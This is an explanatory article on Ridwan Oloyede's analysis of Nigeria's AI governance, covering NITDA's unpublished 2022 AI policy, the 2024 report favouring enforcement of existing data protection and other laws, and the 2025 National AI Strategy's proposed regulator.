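# Ridwan Oloyede on Nigeria's national AI policy, strategy and bills

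## Ridwan Oloyede and NITDA's call for a national AI policy, 2022–2023

Ridwan Oloyede is a Nigerian lawyer and technology policy adviser who works mainly on data protection, the law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. He co-founded Tech Hive Advisory, a firm that researches and advises on technology policy in Africa and Europe. He has also written, mostly with colleagues, about how Nigeria should govern artificial intelligence (AI).

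NITDA, the federal government's information technology agency, began work on a national AI policy in 2022. In 2023 its parent ministry started on a national AI strategy, which it published in September 2025. Members of the National Assembly, the federal legislature, have also introduced several AI bills. None had become law by August 2026, when Buza and Taha (2026), writing for the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, described a framework of strategy documents, general laws and rules for particular sectors.

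### Oloyede's career

According to *Ridwan Oloyede*, an undated profile in The PAL Magazine, Oloyede chose law believing that a lawyer could stay out of court, but spent his first two and a half years in litigation. He then joined Famsville Solicitors, a commercial firm, where he set up and led the technology law practice as an early-stage associate. He holds a master's degree in law and technology from Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

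He leads Tech Hive's teams on AI governance and technology policy. According to a speaker biography from ISSA, an association of information security professionals, he also coordinates the firm's policy interventions. He therefore probably saw the positions Tech Hive took in public, though this is an inference from a job description, and the firm has many other authors.

Sources differ on his post at the Center for Law and Innovation, a pan-African centre in Kigali, Rwanda. PrivCon Nigeria's *Ridwan Oloyede* lists him as associate director and The PAL Magazine lists him as director, but both pages are undated. His biography in *Speaker details*, for an International Bar Association conference in September 2023, does not mention the centre, so he probably joined later, and director is probably his current title. That biography already lists him as an expert at the Council of Europe's Data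 Protection Unit and a member of a privacy working group at the US standards agency NIST.

### The public bodies

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, which in 2022 was still called the Ministry of Communications and Digital Economy, sets the government's direction for the sector. Its plan for 2023–2027, summarised by the law firm Templars (2024), has five pillars: knowledge; policy; infrastructure; trade; and innovation, entrepreneurship and capital. Two of the several agencies under the ministry are relevant here.

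The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) writes standards, guidelines and frameworks for information technology. Its statutory task ranges from planning and research to the "regulation of IT practices, activities and systems", as quoted by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). NITDA has an AI centre, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which promotes research and builds skills but is not a regulator. Paradigm Initiative's *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria* (2021) dates the centre's opening in Abuja to 13 November 2020.

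The other agency is the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), which enforces the Nigeria Data Protection Act. The Act dates from 12 June 2023, according to Mondaq's *Recap of major data privacy and protection trends in Nigeria in 2023*. NITDA was the first to regulate data protection, under a 2019 regulation, and Ojedokun and Oloyede counted two sanctions that it issued in 2021 in *Legislative prediction for privacy and data protection in Nigeria in 2022*. In February 2022 the minister gave the role to a new Nigeria Data Protection Bureau, which worked for sixteen months without a law to establish it. Tsebee, Ojedokun and Oloyede recorded a continuing debate about the bureau's legitimacy in *Data Protection in Nigeria*. The 2023 Act turned the bureau into the NDPC. NITDA had therefore lost its data protection role only six months before it took up AI policy in August 2022, and Oloyede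 had been closely following which body held which power, and under what law.

### Policy, strategy and law

A policy sets out principles and a general direction. A strategy adds goals, actions and usually a timetable. The executive issues both, so a minister can replace them, and a citizen cannot normally go to court because a company ignored one. An Act of the National Assembly creates rights and duties that courts can enforce. Agencies can also issue binding regulations, such as the data protection regulation of 2019, under powers that an Act gives them. An AI policy from NITDA would therefore bind companies only if a regulation or an Act followed it.

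Section 37 of the Data Protection Act is an example of what a law adds. As African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* explains, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception applies, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. However, in its annual report for 2024, the NDPC found that many organisations seemed to disregard the requirement for real human involvement in decisions, and called the practice "quite notorious in credit scoring".

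Making such a law takes a long time. A bill starts in either the Senate or the House of Representatives, which only takes note of it at first reading. At second reading, members debate its general principles and decide whether it should proceed. A committee then examines the text, often with a public hearing, and reports back. The chamber considers the report and takes a final vote at third reading. The other chamber repeats these steps, the two agree on a single text, and the bill goes to the president. Under the 1999 Constitution, the president has 30 days to assent, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a refusal.

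Bills can fail at any of these points, and the yearly reviews that Oloyede co-wrote contain several examples. The Digital Rights and Freedom Bill reached the president, who declined assent in 2019. Its sponsors brought it back, and at the end of 2022 Tsebee and colleagues found it stuck at the committee report stage, along with bills on electronic transactions, electronic government and health records. A year later, *Legislative Predictions for Privacy and Data Protection in Nigeria 2024*, by Adegoroye, Mbamalu, Oloyede and two others, listed these among the bills abandoned in the previous legislative cycle. The Data Protection Act went much faster because the government sponsored it. The Federal Executive Council, the president's cabinet, approved the bill in January 2023, and the new president signed it in June.

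A policy needs none of this. The cabinet's approval is enough, which makes it quicker to adopt and also easier to drop.

### The call of August 2022

On 11 August 2022, Hadiza Umar, NITDA's head of corporate affairs, announced that the minister, Isa Ali Ibrahim, had directed the agency to develop a National Artificial Intelligence Policy. *NITDA Directed to Develop National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Umar, 2022) gave the aims as maximising the benefits of AI, mitigating its risks and addressing the "complexities" of its daily use. The public could respond through two online forms, one for written contributions and one for volunteering as an expert. The statement included no draft text or closing date.

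Umar cited section 6 of the NITDA Act 2007, under which the agency develops standards, guidelines and frameworks, as the legal authority. Condia's *How to contribute to NITDA's National Artificial Intelligence Policy* cited the Act's wider wording on planning, research, standardisation and regulation. Either basis seems sufficient for drafting a policy. It is less clear whether the Act would have let NITDA enforce that policy against a bank or a hospital, and the call did not cover this.

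NITDA's call drew 351 applications from would-be experts in Nigeria and abroad, its director general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, said in a March 2023 speech (Abdullahi, 2023, *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria*). The agency chose 63 of the applicants, and the group first met on 19 October 2022.

### What Tech Hive contributed

Tech Hive Advisory had examined NITDA's capacity for AI work shortly before the call. *Developing AI Talent for the Nigerian Public Service*, which the firm produced in 2022 with Ikigai Innovation Initiative, a non-profit policy centre, starts from a shortage of senior specialists in emerging technology. It argues that this limits the government's ability both to regulate AI and to use it. The contributors are Akin Agunbiade, Sandra Musa and Tolulope Ogundele; Oloyede is not among them.

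The three contributors attributed the shortage to low pay and off-putting public service rules. Pay is lower than in the private sector, and under the 2007 Act NITDA's board can appoint, promote and discipline staff but has no power over wages. A 2021 bill would have let it set pay together with the national salaries commission. The public service rules forbid a second full-time job or private practice, and civil servants need a supervisor's permission to write for a newspaper. The contributors proposed better pay, a visa for senior foreign experts, fellowships at NCAIR that would pair those experts with young Nigerians, and retraining for existing staff. They conceded that the visa might be "dead on arrival" without wider reform and better funding of public institutions.

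They also described a dispute over which public body should store government data. The National Bureau of Statistics said that agencies should store their data with it under the Statistics Act, but a 2016 presidential directive had assigned that role to the National Identity Management Commission. Six years later, the contributors saw no consensus. The dispute is an early example in the firm's work of two public bodies with a claim to the same task, though it was not about AI regulation as such.

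NITDA's expert group was one way to deal with the staffing problem, since it brought in 63 specialists without hiring them. Abdullahi promised them letters of commendation in his speech. This arrangement may be enough for writing a document, but supervising companies year after year would require permanent staff.

The firm's direct involvement with the policy came in October 2022, when it endorsed a civil society brief addressed to NCAIR. Khadijah El-Usman, a programme officer at the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, wrote it, and twelve organisations and individuals endorsed it, among them the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter and the Nigeria Network of NGOs. El-Usman (2022), in *A Human Centric Artificial Intelligence Policy In Nigeria*, used "policy" and "strategy" more or less interchangeably for the document that the government was preparing. The recommendations were:

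- Research into Nigeria's objectives, strengths and limits in AI before the government settles its plans, and impact assessments of the systems that organisations deploy.
- Public education and training in digital skills and AI ethics, in forms that suit Nigerian contexts and languages.
- Constitutional rights at the centre of the document, especially dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination, with a guide to applying the relevant human rights instruments.
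- Consultation across sectors, including medicine, education and the media. Paradigm Initiative's own research had found at least 75 organisations in Nigeria that used AI.
- An implementation plan issued alongside the document, possibly with incentives, so that it would not lie idle after adoption.
- A route to remedy for people whom AI systems harm, through email addresses, portals and staff assigned to complaints.

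These rested on seven principles from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, including proportionality, transparency and human oversight. The brief relied on the Constitution, the existing cybercrime law, international human rights standards and two bills then pending, one on digital rights and one on data protection. El-Usman did not ask for a new AI law.

The brief is stronger on rights and consultation than on enforcement. El-Usman cited the state's duty to provide effective remedies, including through the courts, but the brief's practical measures leave complaints to whoever carries out the strategy. Someone with a complaint about a government agency's system would therefore start by writing to that agency. The brief proposes no penalties and does not say which regulator should take the lead.

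Tech Hive's endorsement shows that the firm supported the brief, though it may not have agreed with every line. The endorsement does not make the text Oloyede's, and his name does not appear in it. On privacy, for instance, El-Usman wrote that all data collection in the life of an AI system should have the consent of all parties. A data protection lawyer might well have put the point differently, because the data protection regulation then in force also allowed organisations to process data on other grounds, such as performing a contract.

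Oloyede appears to have made no public submission or comment on the call. He may have taken part privately, since Abdullahi did not name the 63 experts in the speech. The review of 2022 that Oloyede wrote with Tsebee and Ojedokun covers NITDA's draft national data strategy but not the AI policy. Its subject is data protection, so little can be inferred from the omission.

### The draft and its fate

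The expert group worked in seven clusters and held more than eight virtual meetings. Its draft covered education and research, finance, health, media and telecommunications, labour and productivity, security, and a catch-all area called "general and special issues", which included safe and responsible AI and the online visibility of Nigerian culture. Human rights, the focus of El-Usman's brief, had no cluster of their own. The draft may still have addressed them throughout, but this can't be checked without a published version.

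On 7 March 2023 Abdullahi thanked the group at its final meeting and said that NITDA's secretariat would now prepare the document for publication. ITPulse's report the next day, *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence ready for transmission to Federal Executive Council* (2023), overstated how close the policy was to completion. It also dated the call for experts to October 2022, two months late. By ITPulse's own account, the text was a first draft, and NITDA still had to write an implementation plan, take the draft to its stakeholders and send it to the ministry, which would pass it to the cabinet. The planned implementation document matched one of El-Usman's requests, although nothing shows that the brief was the reason.

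When the experts finished the AI policy, President Muhammadu Buhari's government had less than three months left in office. The data protection bill survived the change of government, but it had cabinet approval by January, and the president had asked the legislature to act on it quickly. The AI policy had neither advantage. The change of government seems the most likely reason the policy stalled, though no source gives it as the reason.

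By August 2023 the new minister, Bosun Tijani, had started on a national AI strategy. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy presented it as "building on existing work done by" NITDA. The ministry described that work as an effort towards a strategy, whereas NITDA had spoken of a policy. BusinessDay explicitly linked the strategy to the previous year's policy. The lead had passed from NITDA to the ministry. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) records the final arrangement, in which the ministry leads and NITDA is a key implementing body. It is unknown how much of the volunteers' text went into the strategy.

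Oloyede wrote about the policy at the end of 2023, in predictions for 2024 with Adegoroye and others, a few months before his longer report on AI regulation with Dorcas Tsebee. The predictions noted that the policy NITDA had begun drafting in 2022 was "yet to be published". They did not criticise its contents, which the writers had presumably not seen, and forecast "significant progress with the strategy, policy and bills" that year. The ministry issued a draft strategy in August 2024. NITDA's policy seems never to have been published, and there is no public sign that the cabinet approved it.

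## The March 2024 report and its case for using existing law first

Oloyede's fullest treatment of AI regulation is *State of AI Regulation in Africa* (Tsebee and Oloyede, 2024), a report he wrote with Dorcas Tsebee. It surveyed what African governments had done about AI and recommended what they should do next. Tech Hive published it jointly with the Center for Law and Innovation. Six other people contributed, including Victoria Adaramola and Mercy King'Ori. Because Tsebee and Oloyede signed the text together, no passage can safely be attributed to Oloyede alone.

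The survey covers 55 countries, and its recommendations are for the continent as a whole. Applying them to Nigeria therefore takes some inference.

### What counts as regulation

In a footnote, Tsebee and Oloyede define AI regulation as the "strategic policy measures" that countries or organisations take to manage AI, including preparing for its adoption, enabling its use and reducing its risks. These measures may be strategies, policies or "targeted legal interventions". The definition is broader than the binding rules most lawyers would expect, and it would cover a government's plan to train data scientists.

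The definition suits a survey from early 2024, when no African country had passed an AI law and a narrower definition would have left little to describe. However, it can easily lead readers to overestimate a country's progress. For example, Tsebee and Oloyede count Nigeria among the 15 countries with an expert body on AI because it has NCAIR, which has no regulatory powers.

They also found that only Rwanda had a national AI policy. Their other main counts are now out of date. More recent figures are in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* and in *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard run by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya.

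| African countries with | March 2024 (Tsebee and Oloyede) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | 5 | 17 (OECD) |
| A data protection law | 37 | 44 (CIPIT) |
| An authority to enforce that law | 29 | 37 (CIPIT) |

The growth in strategies is smaller than it looks. The OECD includes Rwanda, which Tsebee and Oloyede listed under policies, and dates Egypt's strategy to 2020 and Tunisia's to 2022, though neither was among the five strategies they listed. By the OECD's dates, eight countries had a strategy at the end of 2023, so the number has roughly doubled since then. The data protection figures are easier to compare and, if anything, understate the change, because CIPIT counts only operating authorities, while Tsebee and Oloyede included any that a government had set up or designated.

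### Nigeria in the survey

Tsebee and Oloyede mention Nigeria under most of their headings. The main items are:

- **The national AI policy.** NITDA's draft was awaiting approval and "pending publication".
- **A national AI strategy.** Tsebee and Oloyede expected the minister's planned strategy to complement the policy with specific actions and targets for research, education and investment.
- **The National Data Strategy.** It recognised AI and had a governance pillar that covered responsible use.
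- **Rules on robo-advisers.** These are programs that give automated investment advice. The securities regulator's rules, dated August 2021, require providers to register, and they emphasise transparency and the governance of algorithms.
- **A code of practice on generative AI.** NITDA had announced plans for one in 2023.

They also noted three AI bills, one from 2021 and two from 2023, and Nigeria's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety that governments agreed to at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

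Of these, only the robo-adviser rules placed duties on companies specifically because they used AI. The rest were plans, drafts and declarations. The securities regulator had acted under powers it already held, more than two years before Tsebee and Oloyede wrote, while NITDA's policy was still unpublished. This is probably the best Nigerian evidence for their argument about existing law, though they didn't present it that way.

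### Data protection authorities as "proxy regulators"

Tsebee and Oloyede thought data protection authorities were increasingly likely to become the "proxy regulators" of AI. These authorities already supervise the use of personal data, which many AI systems depend on. Of the 37 data protection laws in the survey, 33 gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and 30 made fairness a principle of data processing.

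Some authorities had already used their powers in this way. Morocco's authority announced a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, extended it to the end of 2020 and published opinions on the technology. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The Mauritian authority issued a guide to health data and AI. None of the examples was Nigerian, which is unsurprising because the NDPC had existed in its current form for only nine months.

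The NDPC has since moved in the same direction. According to Afriwise's *Regulating artificial intelligence in Nigeria*, the NDPC's General Application and Implementation Directive of 2025 requires organisations that process personal data with AI to carry out a data privacy impact assessment. They must also take account of the right concerning automated decisions and include safeguards for children and other vulnerable groups.

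In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a global privacy organisation, described a similar pattern in seven African countries. Its analysts called it a "backdoor" method of regulating AI, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor to regulate* (2026). This support isn't fully independent, because King'Ori, who leads the Forum's work in Africa, contributed to the 2024 report.

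King'Ori also told TechCabal that data protection laws "really don't cover all aspects of digital governance". A program that diagnoses crop disease from photographs of leaves may give farmers ruinous advice without using any personal data. The NDPC would have little power over it, though a consumer protection regulator might have more. Emmanuel Salami and Iheanyi Nwankwo argued in an academic article that even within data protection, Nigeria's framework might be inadequate for the challenges AI poses.

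### The argument, step by step

Tsebee and Oloyede described three positions in the debate. Some people wanted regulation immediately, and others wanted to build infrastructure first. A third group held that not every new technology needs its own law, since existing laws already cover many of the risks. Tsebee and Oloyede didn't adopt this third view outright, and they saw a growing consensus that AI needs "some form of regulation". Their recommendation on existing law nevertheless builds on it. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

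1. Many of the harms that AI causes are familiar. They include misuse of personal data, misleading products, unequal treatment, copying of protected work and abuse of market power.
2. Laws on data protection, consumers, discrimination, intellectual property and competition already deal with these harms, usually whatever technology the offender uses.
3. Regulators can therefore act promptly, and should enforce these laws before anyone introduces new ones.
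4. Where the laws fall short, regulators should add subsidiary rules for their sectors, or the legislature should amend the Acts.
5. A new AI statute should come only after that, to deal with whatever remains.

Tsebee and Oloyede wrote that existing laws should be "optimised" before new legislation, but they gave no test for deciding when a country has done enough of this and needs a new Act.

Nigeria has most of the laws needed for using existing law first. Buza and Taha list the Data Protection Act 2023, the Copyright Act 2022 and the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2018 among those that govern AI-related activities. Coverage is weakest on discrimination, because Nigeria has no general equality act and protection depends largely on the Constitution and narrower statutes, such as the one on disability.

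Tsebee and Oloyede seem to take two positions on whether existing law can handle algorithmic bias. The first challenge they list is that African countries have no dedicated AI laws and that their current laws cannot deal adequately with ethical problems such as biased algorithms. Yet their only example of what existing law can do is also about algorithmic bias. The two passages are compatible if regulators can start on the problem with existing law and amendments then complete the work, which may or may not be true in Nigeria.

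### The example applied to a loan and a job

Tsebee and Oloyede illustrated this in a single sentence, writing that a human rights commission should be able to use its authority over constitutional rights against discrimination to tackle algorithmic bias. Nigeria's National Human Rights Commission can investigate complaints and, since a 2010 amendment to its Act, award compensation that a court can enforce. Section 42 of the Constitution protects citizens from discrimination on grounds that include sex, ethnic group and place of origin.

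TechCabal cites an audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, published in July 2025. At one major Nigerian lender, the approval rate was 23% lower for women than for men, even though women had a 17% better repayment record. The audit traced the gap to the lender's training data.

The woman must first find out that software made the decision. The Data Protection Act helps by requiring companies to tell people about automated decision-making (Osazuwa, Akinmodun and colleagues, *TMT 2025*, 2025). Section 37 then lets her ask for a person to intervene. But that person may simply trust the score, and will look only at her file, which would not show that the lender treats women worse in general.

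The commission could look beyond the one file by asking the lender for approval and repayment rates by sex, then comparing women with men who have similar incomes and credit histories. If women still did worse, the commission would have evidence that no single applicant could collect.

The law is a bigger problem than the evidence. The main part of section 42 concerns laws and "executive or administrative action of the government", so a private lender could argue that it isn't bound. The section also refers to treatment "by reason only" of belonging to a group, which fits poorly with a model that isn't given an applicant's sex and relies instead on, say, her type of business. Tsebee and Oloyede didn't discuss either problem.

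The commission would have a stronger case against a public employer. If a federal agency screened job applicants with software that marked down people from certain states, the screening would be government action, and place of origin is a protected ground. If a bank used the same software, the NDPC would probably be the better place to complain. The law firm Stren & Blan Partners, in *Beyond future AI laws*, points out that automated recruitment and credit-scoring tools may already be subject to binding duties under data protection law. Those duties include fairness and apply to private companies.

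Existing law therefore applies to all of these cases, but much more strongly to some than to others. Enforcement alone may not be enough for the private lender, in which case the fourth step of the argument would apply. Even without a general AI Act, the consumer protection regulator could require digital lenders to test their approval rates by sex, or the legislature could extend the ban on discrimination to private credit.

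### The other proposals

Most of the other recommendations concern how to write rules. Tsebee and Oloyede prefer principles to rigid, detailed requirements, because principles can accommodate later technology. Nigeria's data protection law is already principles-based and applies across all sectors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Tsebee and Oloyede also want regulators to write sector-specific rules, after consultation and research, and to make clear whether they are regulating the technology, its uses or both.

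Tsebee and Oloyede's second group of proposals concerns testing. They wanted countries, or the continent as a whole, to create or strengthen institutions like NIST to develop benchmarks and evaluation tools that suit African conditions. They also wanted the law to require red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They proposed that impact assessments cover human rights, energy use and the environment, and thought regulators often overlooked the last two.

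They also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and co-regulation, which combines industry standards with formal law. A related proposal, for "safe harbours", would let companies use sensitive information in experiments to reduce bias. This would help with cases like the loan refusal, because a lender can't easily check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing its applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive.

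The proposals are sensible individually, but Tsebee and Oloyede neither ranked them nor estimated their cost. Several would need scarce specialists. For example, a regulator that receives a red-teaming report needs someone who can tell whether the testing was any good. Principles are also harder for a regulator to apply than a checklist, since officials have to judge what "fair" means in each case and defend that judgement in court.

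### The objection from weak enforcement

The most serious objection to Tsebee and Oloyede's argument is that advice to enforce existing laws first may achieve very little if regulators can't enforce them. Their own chapter on challenges supports this objection. They wrote that laws are "seldom applied" even where they exist, and that many authorities lack money and skilled staff. Their main example is the data protection authority in Mauritius, one of Africa's oldest. Between 2016 and 2022, it couldn't get approval for essential posts, didn't replace staff who left and had too small a budget.

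The digital rights group Access Now also found a general gap between the aims of African data protection laws and their implementation, according to IAPP's *Evaluating African nations comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*. The group blamed exemptions in the laws and a lack of independence. In its annual report for 2024, the NDPC complained about credit scoring, which suggests that Nigeria has the same problem.

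The best reply is that a new AI law would face the same shortage, because a new authority would need its own budget and would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the NDPC and NITDA. The OECD made this point after a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials from 12 African countries, concluding that, where capacity is limited, strengthening the enforcement of existing frameworks "may be more effective than creating new institutions".

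Enforcement also shows signs of improving. In July 2025 the NDPC fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million, about $500,000, for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing, TechCabal reported. Tech Hive Advisory's *The Year of the Teeth* (2025) describes 2025 as the year in which Africa's data protection laws gained real force. The MultiChoice case shows that the NDPC is willing to fine a large company, but it was not about AI and does not show that the NDPC can audit a credit-scoring model.

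The reply seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer existing regulators to a new one, but it doesn't make the existing ones effective. That would take money, staff and independence, and none of the ten recommendations in the 2024 report deals directly with regulators' budgets. This is a significant gap, given how clearly Tsebee and Oloyede had diagnosed the problem.

### Later work

Tech Hive published a second edition on 1 April 2025, which updates the analysis and expands the recommendations, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *State of AI Regulation in Africa* (2025). The summary of the first edition named infrastructure, governance and regulation as the main hurdles. The new summary adds several others, including funding and capacity, so the firm now seems to give these problems more prominence. The announcement doesn't name the second edition's authors, so its positions are best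 attributed to the firm.

Oloyede stated his own view most clearly in an interview on the podcast The Data Diva, probably from late 2025. He said, as a personal opinion, that he was "not a big fan of making technology a focus of regulation". He suggested that countries should "play with what we have currently", partly because of the cost of new authorities. This answers the enforcement objection, which the 2024 report left unanswered. He was also firmer than the report, which presents the case against technology-specific law as one perspective among several.

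Oloyede gave two further reasons. The first was what he called the "precision trap". A law that defines a technology too exactly creates new problems, and if the technology changes, for instance by becoming more autonomous, the legislature must amend the law, which is slow. He accepted, however, that rules sometimes need to be specific. The second reason, usually known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that regulators who act early don't yet know what a technology will do, while those who wait may find it too well established to change. Oloyede favoured consultation and supervised experiments before rule-making, and pointed out that markets, technical design and social behaviour can also regulate.

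Oloyede is open to some new AI laws, though. In *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence*, he and Adaramola were largely favourable to a bill that would create a new AI authority, alongside amendments to Angola's data protection law. They called the combination "a sophisticated regulatory strategy". The bill would make developers and providers liable for harm regardless of fault, so a victim would not need to prove how a system failed. Such a rule would help the woman refused a loan in Nigeria, and regulators could not easily produce it by enforcing existing law. Oloyede and Adaramola still thought implementation would be the main difficulty, because both Angolan bodies would have to build expertise quickly and avoid disputes over which of them was in charge.

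## The National AI Strategy, from the 2024 draft to the 2025 text

The National AI Strategy is the government's plan for developing, using and governing AI from 2025 to 2029. Most of it concerns computing capacity, skills and start-ups. In its governance proposals, the ministry called for a new regulator, whereas Tsebee and Oloyede had argued for using existing law first.

### How the ministry made the strategy

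In a 2023 white paper, Tijani promised to involve leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world, ITPulse reported. The main event was a workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024. According to the ministry's draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (FMCIDE, 2024), it brought together more than 120 people from Nigeria and abroad. They formed eight working groups, including one on policy and governance and another on safety and regulation. Each group set goals, chose initiatives to meet them, and drew up a rough timetable with indicators of progress and people responsible for specific initiatives.

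According to the OECD, the ministry released the draft in early August 2024 and took comments until January 2025. The launch date is less clear. In April 2025 the business news site Nairametrics ran the headline *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025), but the ministry did not publish the final text until 19 September. Digital Policy Alert records that the ministry published it as a "living document", which suggests that the ministry expects to revise it.

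The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with a list of 151 contributors. Huawei has seven entries, Meta has five, and the data protection authority has one, under the name it used until 2023, the Nigeria Data Protection Bureau. Nobody from the consumer protection or human rights commissions is listed, nor is Oloyede or anyone else from Tech Hive. The regulators that already enforce the relevant laws seem to have had a small part in the process, although the list can't show who influenced the text.

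### What the draft proposed

Two of the draft's five pillars deal with ethics and governance. The main proposals were:

- **National AI principles.** These would state the values that guide how people develop and use AI in Nigeria. A separate set of ethical principles would cover matters such as inclusion, accountability and "decoloniality".
- **A regulator.** An "AI Governance Regulatory Body" would oversee the principles, "ensure compliance with ethical standards, and mediate potential disputes".
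- **An ethics expert group.** Members from universities, industry, government and civil society would advise on AI ethics and oversee how organisations develop and deploy the technology.
- **An ethics assessment.** A standard method would help to evaluate AI projects before deployment and throughout their use.
- **A risk management framework.** This would set out how to identify, assess and reduce safety and security risks. The ministry recommended NIST's framework, which groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

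The regulator and the expert group would both oversee ethics, and the ministry didn't explain how they would divide the work. It also gave the expert group a second name, "National AI Ethics Commission", which sounds more like a public authority than a panel of advisers. The regulator's status is also unclear, because the draft describes it as an "independent body" and, one sentence later, as a "cross-functional AI governance group". A group drawn from several agencies might coordinate them well but would not be independent of them.

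The ministry also proposed to develop a "National AI Policy Framework". It mentioned NITDA's 2022 call for an AI policy and, confusingly, listed a "National Policy on AI and Robotics" among existing policies. Since the ministry planned to write a new framework, it probably didn't regard NITDA's unpublished policy as finished.

The implementation plan is the weakest part of the draft. It has four headings, on governance structure, milestones, monitoring and funding, but no text under them. The workshop groups had drawn up timetables and named people responsible, so the ministry had at least some material for this chapter.

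### What changed in the final text

The governance proposals changed little, judging by the OECD's summary of the final text. The table's count of 34 measures comes from Buza and Taha's *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (2026).

| | Draft, August 2024 | Final text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024–2028 | 2025–2029 |
| Implementation measures | 32 | 34 |
| Regulator | "This independent body" | "an independent AI Governance Regulatory Body" |
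| Ethics group | "High-Level AI Ethics Expert Group", or a national commission | "a dedicated AI Ethics Expert Group" |
| Risk framework | "potential safety and security risks" | "economic, ethical, societal, and technical risks" |

The wider scope of the risk framework is probably not a real change, because the draft's chapter on risk already used almost the same four categories. The OECD doesn't mention the national AI principles. The ministry presumably kept them, since overseeing them was the regulator's main task in the draft.

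Other parts of the text also stayed much the same. The ministry kept its targets of giving 70% of young workers AI skills and cutting unemployment by five percentage points. References 30 to 72 in the final bibliography keep the numbers they had in the draft, and most still have June 2024 access dates. The document grew from 73 pages to 80, but the list of contributors accounts for five of the seven added pages. Five months of comments therefore seem to have had little effect on the substance.

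The ministry may have done more on implementation. The OECD records that the final strategy has a monitoring mechanism, which the draft did not describe. But funding remained a problem. In July 2025 the technology news site Techsoma was still concerned about the lack of detailed timelines and funding mechanisms. Samson Akintaro, writing for Nairametrics, later cited a report on AI policy in Africa in 2025 that found no dedicated funding for the strategy.

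### The strategy and the March 2024 recommendations

Oloyede appears not to have commented publicly on either version of the strategy. The nearest source is an article by his Tech Hive colleague Victoria Adaramola, *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, which treats the governance proposals as evidence that Nigeria is a "strong proponent for AI regulation", but this is not evidence of Oloyede's view.

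The strategy can still be compared with the recommendations that Oloyede and Tsebee published five months before the draft. The comparison is not Oloyede's, and he might weigh the points differently.

Tsebee and Oloyede wanted regulators to make full use of current laws before legislators wrote new ones. The ministry described the strategy as "premised on existing policies and regulations" and listed the Data Protection Act, the competition and consumer protection law and the cybercrime law. But the strategy gave the bodies that enforce these laws no specific tasks in AI. The gap seems to remain in the final text. In *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), Chukwuyere Izuogu, a lawyer and one of the strategy's 151 listed contributors, was still urging the government to recognise data protection authorities as "key partners in AI governance".

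**Impact assessments.** The strategy includes an ethics assessment, which is close to what Tsebee and Oloyede wanted, but it is not binding. The binding duty came from an NDPC directive that took effect in the same month as the final strategy. According to Buza and Taha, the directive requires organisations that use AI to carry out impact assessments, test their tools in low-risk settings, monitor them after deployment and stop using them if they can't reduce the risks enough. The NDPC had used an existing law to impose much of what the ministry was still planning, at least for systems that process personal data.

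Like the March 2024 report, the draft has no budget for enforcement. The ministry rated a general funding shortfall as a risk of medium likelihood and high impact, and suggested seeking more public and private money. It also proposed a fund, but for research and development.

The ministry leads the strategy and NITDA helps carry it out, so it is reasonably clear who should deliver the programmes on skills and computing. It is much less clear who should supervise companies until a new regulator exists. Anyone harmed by a faulty AI system would still have to rely on the NDPC, the consumer protection commission or the courts.

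The two documents agree on some other points. Tsebee and Oloyede wanted African institutions to develop testing methods like NIST's, and the ministry adopted NIST's framework as a model. Tsebee and Oloyede also thought that regulators neglected AI's environmental effects. The draft proposes grants for AI projects that address environmental problems, and computing centres that would take less than half of their power from the national grid. But the documents differ on the order of work, because the ministry planned a new body without first identifying what existing laws and regulators lacked.

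### Babalola's critique

Olumide Babalola, a Nigerian privacy and digital rights lawyer, published a detailed response to the draft in August 2024. His main criticisms concerned the document's purpose, its treatment of privacy and the proposed regulator.

Babalola struggled to find a clear statement of the strategy's purpose. This seems a little harsh, because the draft has a vision statement and three broad objectives, although they come after more than twenty pages of background. He also argued that a national strategy should show how the government will allocate resources to its goals, and he could find no such allocation in the draft. This criticism is stronger, because the draft's funding section is empty.

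On privacy, he noted that "human rights" appears only three times in the draft's 73 pages and that the draft never refers to the Constitution. The draft lists privacy among the intended results of its ethics pillar but omits it from the suggested principles on the next page. He also found basic legal errors. The ministry dated the data protection law to 2024 in one place and 2023 in another, and cited a repealed copyright act instead of the 2022 act.

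The most serious error was the ministry's claim that the Data Protection Act "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts". Babalola pointed to section 37, on automated decisions, and to the Act's rules on accuracy, retention and the reuse of data, all of which apply when an AI system processes personal data. The mistake matters because a government that thinks its current law barely covers AI has more reason to want a new regulator.

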